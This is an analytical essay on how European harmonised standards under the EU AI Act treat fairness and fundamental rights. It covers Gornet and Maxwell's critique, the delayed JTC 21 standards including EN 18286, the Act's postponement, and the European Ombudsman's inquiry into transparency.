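Gornet and Maxwell want standards to supply a common vocabulary, agreed ways of measuring, and a catalogue of the known fairness measures. Standards could also explain how to run a risk management system and carry out an impact assessment, what a conformity assessment should contain, and what an ethics officer or board may decide. Published scores would let customers compare products and would encourage companies to compete on fairness.

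Gornet and Maxwell would have standards leave open which definition of fairness to use in a given case and which population groups to test, as well as thresholds and trade-offs. A standard could thus explain to the CV-screening company how to compare the scores of men and women, but could not set the largest acceptable gap between them.

Howard and colleagues' results illustrate what Gornet and Maxwell think a standard can and cannot settle. Howard and colleagues plotted the 126 algorithms by accuracy and by equality between groups, then discarded every algorithm that another one beat on both counts, which left nine. One of these failed to match photographs of the same person in about 0.22% of cases and scored 0.54 on the Gini-based measure, where lower is fairer. Another failed in 0.38% of cases but scored 0.37. A standard could require a vendor to show this comparison, but Gornet and Maxwell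 would leave open questions such as which of the two algorithms an airport should buy.

Gornet and Maxwell give two reasons for excluding performance thresholds, and the first is weak. They say it is nearly impossible to establish them for AI because its behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the situation and the training data. Yet they acknowledge that product standards already set error rates for safety components, and statisticians routinely test whether an error rate exceeds a limit.

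Their second reason is legal. A fairness threshold would be like a permitted level of discrimination, and a company that met it could call its system "fair enough" and stop improving it. This is a good argument against using a score to decide whether a system is lawful, but a weaker one against using it to decide when to investigate. Indirect discrimination can be justified, so a gap between groups is a reason to look more closely but does not settle whether anyone broke the law. A standard could require the provider to investigate above a certain gap without declaring everything below it lawful. Somebody would still have to choose the number, but that is a smaller matter than deciding how much discrimination to allow. Meding notes that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a metric in 2021 that draws on the Court of Justice's case law, so some lawyers see a use for such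 numbers.

Wachter is also among the scholars Gornet and Maxwell rely on most. With Johann Laux and Brent Mittelstadt, she proposed in 2024 that standards should provide for "ethical disclosure by default". As Gornet and Maxwell describe it, standards would supply metrics that give meaningful information to users, regulators and judges, who would then assess compliance with fundamental rights in context. Both this proposal and Gornet and Maxwell's own would keep standards bodies away from hard value judgements. Gornet and Maxwell also leave room for standards on a company's internal organisation, while ethical disclosure depends more on outsiders reading the metrics and acting on them.

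The AI Act already requires part of this disclosure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider's technical documentation must list the system's accuracy metrics, justify them and give results for the groups the system affects. But this documentation is for checking compliance, and a rejected job applicant, who would have the strongest reason to use the figures, does not automatically receive it.

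### What the presumption covers

A defender of the AI Act could reply to Gornet and Maxwell that, under the Act, standards do not have to certify respect for a right. The presumption of conformity covers only duties in the Act, and many of these require a process, such as managing risks, keeping records or documenting a design. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for finding bias without deciding whether the company has discriminated. The presumption does not extend to the Charter or the EU's equality directives, so an applicant rejected because of her ethnic origin by software that meets the standard could still bring a discrimination claim.

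This reply defeats the broadest version of Gornet and Maxwell's argument. If the CE mark certifies only compliance with product law, a discriminatory system can carry it without contradiction, though that is regrettable. The reply works less well for duties that concern results. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that deciding what level is appropriate involves value judgments as well as technical ones.

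Gornet and Maxwell give the example of an app for detecting melanoma. If 2 people in 1,000 had the disease, an app that always answered "no melanoma" would be right 99.8% of the time while missing every case. Even a better accuracy score would count a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Developers therefore have to choose metrics, balance them against each other, choose the test data and decide what result is good enough. If a standard settled these questions, an authority enforcing Article 15 would have to start by presuming that the answers were adequate. Formally, the authority would be presuming only that the app was appropriately accurate, but those answers could determine whether the app served patients with darker skin, for example, equally well.

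The article's argument is strongest where a duty depends on what is "appropriate" or "acceptable", but it gives little reason to distrust standards for record-keeping and documentation.

### Thresholds set by providers

Leaving thresholds out of standards creates a different problem, because the provider then makes the first value choice about what is acceptable, and it profits from a lenient threshold. Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to make that choice, but they usually become involved only after a product is on sale, if at all. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own product.

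More recent work suggests that standards will probably leave the hard value choices open. In 2024 Gornet and Maxwell expected harmonised standards always to aim at thresholds because of their legal effects. But in her 2025 doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet found that standards bodies were avoiding these choices by keeping their texts general. She analysed 436 ethics charters and interviewed experts on the European committee, who were confused by the Act's emphasis on ethics and rights. In her view, the standards are starting to repeat the charters' principles without turning them into usable requirements. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly observes that, in standardisation more widely, rights and ethics appear only in technical reports that contain no binding requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the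 accuracy standard to support procedures and leave the main value choices to providers, and ultimately to enforcement agencies.

Some researchers welcome this flexibility. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness, recommends setting clear requirements and letting providers choose their own tests, metrics and thresholds within them. This makes sense for robustness, because providers have their own reasons to avoid failures. It is less reassuring for discrimination, which harms other people. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) would instead build fairness metrics and acceptable thresholds into fundamental rights impact assessments, which look at a particular use. That answers the objection about context, but organisations would still set their own limits, and most private employers do not have to carry out the assessment.

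Gornet now proposes standards for specific uses, with requirements that reflect the technology and its setting. This departs somewhat from the 2024 article. A standard for hiring software could hardly be specific about bias without favouring some measures over others, and under the article's argument a standard should not choose the definition of fairness even for a single use. Specific standards would also answer only the objection that one rule cannot fit all contexts, since a private committee would have no more authority to make a value choice for hiring than for AI in general.

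That objection concerns who decides, and it does not apply to a public authority. The Commission could set limits for particular uses through common specifications, which it can adopt when standards are inadequate. Article 15 also requires it to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them. Courts could still disagree in an individual case. Without such limits, a company selling CV-screening software decides how large a gap between men's and women's scores to accept, and has to defend its choice only if an authority or a court asks.

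## How the AI Act's standards have been written and supervised

When Gornet and Maxwell wrote their article, JTC 21 had not finished any of the standards the Commission wanted for the AI Act. They claimed that private standards bodies lack the expertise and the democratic standing to deal with fundamental rights. The committee's work since then is only a partial test of these claims, because by December 2026 JTC 21 had finished the standard on quality management but not those on risk and bias, which involve harder value choices.

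### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission's first request for standards, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. Slides from the Council of the EU show that the replacement request in 2025 extended the deadline to August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect that same month, so even standards delivered on time would have left companies almost no time to adapt.

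The EU then changed the law. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties now start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to a recital in *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and because member states were late in setting up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

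Parliament and the Council postponed binding duties partly because private organisations had not finished the harmonised standards, even though following them is voluntary. A provider of CV-screening software, for example, could legally have met the requirements in August 2026 by its own methods. The postponement is good evidence for Gornet and Maxwell's claim that companies can hardly do without the standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, drew on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, and likewise call the standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

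The delay is weaker evidence that JTC 21 lacks competence. Disagreement about rights may have slowed the work, but so may the need for many experts to agree on a new subject.

### The fast track of October 2025

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it did well in the public enquiry. The boards had already put off new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025),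 which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates for JTC 21.

During the public enquiry, anyone can comment on a draft standard through a national standards body. The national bodies then normally vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC says that if this vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. An equality organisation might, for example, point out during the enquiry that the draft on bias ignores age discrimination. If the national bodies still supported the draft, CEN and CENELEC could publish it uncorrected, and the Commission would have to catch the defect before citing the standard.

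CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as temporary. It says it consulted consumer, worker, environmental and small-business organisations, and points out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But an enquiry protects outsiders less if their comments cannot change the text that acquires legal effect. Four months later, the European Commission still cited the enquiry as a safeguard for fundamental rights, without mentioning the measures.

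### The first finished standard

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. It went to public enquiry in October 2025. iTeh's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records the close of a vote and formal approval on 11 June 2026, which suggests that the national bodies did hold a final vote. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July.

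The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a Spanish report on the Commission's announcement five days later, calls it the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, shows how much remained to be done after its publication:

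| Subject | Document | Status in the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision systems | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |

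JTC 21 has also published EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but that subject is not one of the ten in the Commission's request.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 covers the governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life cycle, and mainly supports Article 17 of the Act. The citation of EN 18286 therefore shows that the standardisation system can produce a usable standard for internal procedures, which Gornet and Maxwell did not dispute.

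### What the Commission checks

The Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, dated 12 February 2026, partly answers Gornet and Maxwell's doubts about its staff and expertise. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the unit of the Commission's AI Office that supervises the Act's implementation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including staff of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together.

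The Commission concluded from this exercise that it could assess the final standards itself, without the outside consultants it has used in other fields. In this self-assessment, it cites expertise in AI and standardisation but does not mention expertise in discrimination law or other fundamental rights.

The European Commission's rejection of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence against the view that it simply approves what standards bodies give it. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission explains that ISO means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the CV-screening company's software wrongly rejects older applicants who are unlikely to sue, the risk to the company may be small even though the risk to the applicants is not. The Commission noticed that an established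 standard was protecting the wrong party, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. However, a wrong definition of risk is easier to spot than a poor choice of fairness measure.

### A checklist made for products

For its final reviews, the Commission uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in general. Under this checklist, a standard should:

- be coherent with EU legislation, without interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably
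- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- contain appropriate, reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way
- set requirements for the design and properties of the product, not for the company or its competence and resources

These criteria suit a sulphur test for crushed rock but are harder to reconcile with Gornet and Maxwell's advice on fairness. For two laboratories to agree on whether hiring software is biased, the standard would have to specify which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap counts as failure. Gornet and Maxwell want to keep these choices out of standards, but a drafter who followed the criteria strictly would have to make them.

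However, standards are not allowed to interpret the law, and a standard that put a number on the "appropriate" accuracy in Article 15 would arguably do that. Drafters could avoid the problem by setting a reproducible method of measurement without saying what level is appropriate, which is close to what Gornet and Maxwell recommend. But then the test alone would not demonstrate compliance.

The Commission seems to apply the checklist with some flexibility. It cited EN 18286 despite the preference for requirements on the product, although that standard, like Article 17, sets requirements for the provider's organisation. The Commission may therefore also accept procedural standards on risk and bias. Accepting them would be harder to justify for Article 15, which concerns how well the system works.

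### Acceptable risk and bias

The drafters of the risk management standard cannot avoid the question of acceptable risk, because the Act raises it. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until it can judge the remaining ones "acceptable", and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires thresholds, which Gornet and Maxwell want to keep out of standards, but does not set their values.

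A standard could set the values or specify how the provider should choose and justify them. It is unclear from public descriptions of the drafts which approach JTC 21 will take. The title of the bias draft, prEN 18283, includes "concepts, measures and requirements", which could describe either a catalogue of fairness measures or a compulsory test. JTC 21 is also preparing a checklist of AI risks, but only as a non-binding technical report.

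Gornet found that standards bodies keep their texts general, which makes the procedural approach more likely. Under that approach, the company selling CV-screening software would still set its own limit, but would have to record and justify it.

The Commission could set limits itself through common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay. It would reconsider only if it found the finished standards inadequate. So common specifications, the Act's fallback when standards neglect fundamental rights, will probably not be available before the standards on risk and bias are finished.

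### Two counts of who takes part

Whether JTC 21 has the standing to make such choices depends partly on who its members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, published a count of the members in January 2025. JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent a questionnaire two months later. The results of the two seem to contradict each other.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
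|---|---|---|
| Method | The group identified participants itself, as there was no public list | Experts answered questions, including which interests they represent |
| People covered | 143 | Those who replied |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia, 9% from civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

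The gap between the two counts may be small. If 55% of the people in the first count worked for companies or consultancies, 45% did not, and roughly the same groups make up somewhat over 50% in the questionnaire. Self-employed consultants could account for the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultancies with companies, but a consultant filling in the questionnaire might have chosen "independent". Moving eight of the 143 people out of the corporate category would end its majority.

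Both counts may also have missed people. The Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory had identified about 70% of them at most. The questionnaire covered only people who chose to reply, and those who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to do so. The Commission's summary gives neither the response rate nor separate figures for each group, and the full results are on a platform that only participants can enter. The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry made up the majority, but a year later it cited the questionnaire without explaining the change.

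Neither count shows that civil society has a large share. The majority in the questionnaire comes from counting civil society together with three other groups, and government officials and computer scientists do not necessarily represent the people whom hiring software rejects.

Numbers are also an imperfect measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and a representative of the trade union confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also names Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights organisation 5Rights as active participants. JTC 21 therefore has more access to rights expertise than Gornet and Maxwell's general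 account of standards bodies suggests.

Taking part is expensive, however. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but this money has to cover their work on all standards, not only those for AI. The Commission accepts that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. It defends industry's central role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a fair argument about competence, but it does less to establish legitimacy, because the job applicants whom the standards are meant to protect do not use them.

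### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It said the Commission had not made the drafting of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. It proposed using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy and new laws, as a model.

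The rules of CEN and CENELEC prevent most of this. Working documents should stay within the organisations involved. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct bars them from revealing who else took part, or that person's employer, without the person's consent. The Commission had told the group that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication, and that anyone interested could apply to join through a national standards body. That gives access to people with time to participate, but not to a journalist or a rejected job applicant who wants to know who wrote the rules.

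European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she notes that the drafters will have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, which is close to Gornet and Maxwell's view. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it, which she found hard to reconcile with the James Elliott judgment. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including its reviews of the drafts and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

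In its reply, the Commission accepted its duty to monitor the work but refused to extend the expert-group rules to standardisation. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that sell AI and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a sensible objection to copying the rules in full, but it does not explain why experts need not disclose their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

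According to the reply, Commission officials can also see on the online platform which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that person. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured appropriate representation, but without the experts' affiliations it can only partly check these reports.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts at inclusion, but that important questions about transparency remained. The Court of Justice had found a public interest in finished standards in the Public.Resource.Org case, but she noted that it had not decided whether the same might hold for agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for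 a meeting to discuss what legal powers the Commission had to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable and was working to increase the participation of civil society, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards organisations more open, and suggested several ways to do so. Her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more openness.

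The decision weakens Gornet and Maxwell's view that the Commission supervises standards only superficially, because the Ombudsman had inspected internal documents that they could not see. It does not address their argument about legitimacy, because she examined whether the Commission had done its job properly under the existing system, not whether private bodies should make choices about fundamental rights. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

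New legislation could impose a firmer duty of openness. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026), writing for the think tank OpenForum Europe, welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the proposal's aims as faster standardisation and better representation of smaller companies. Parliament and the Council could use the negotiations to require standards bodies to publish their experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings.
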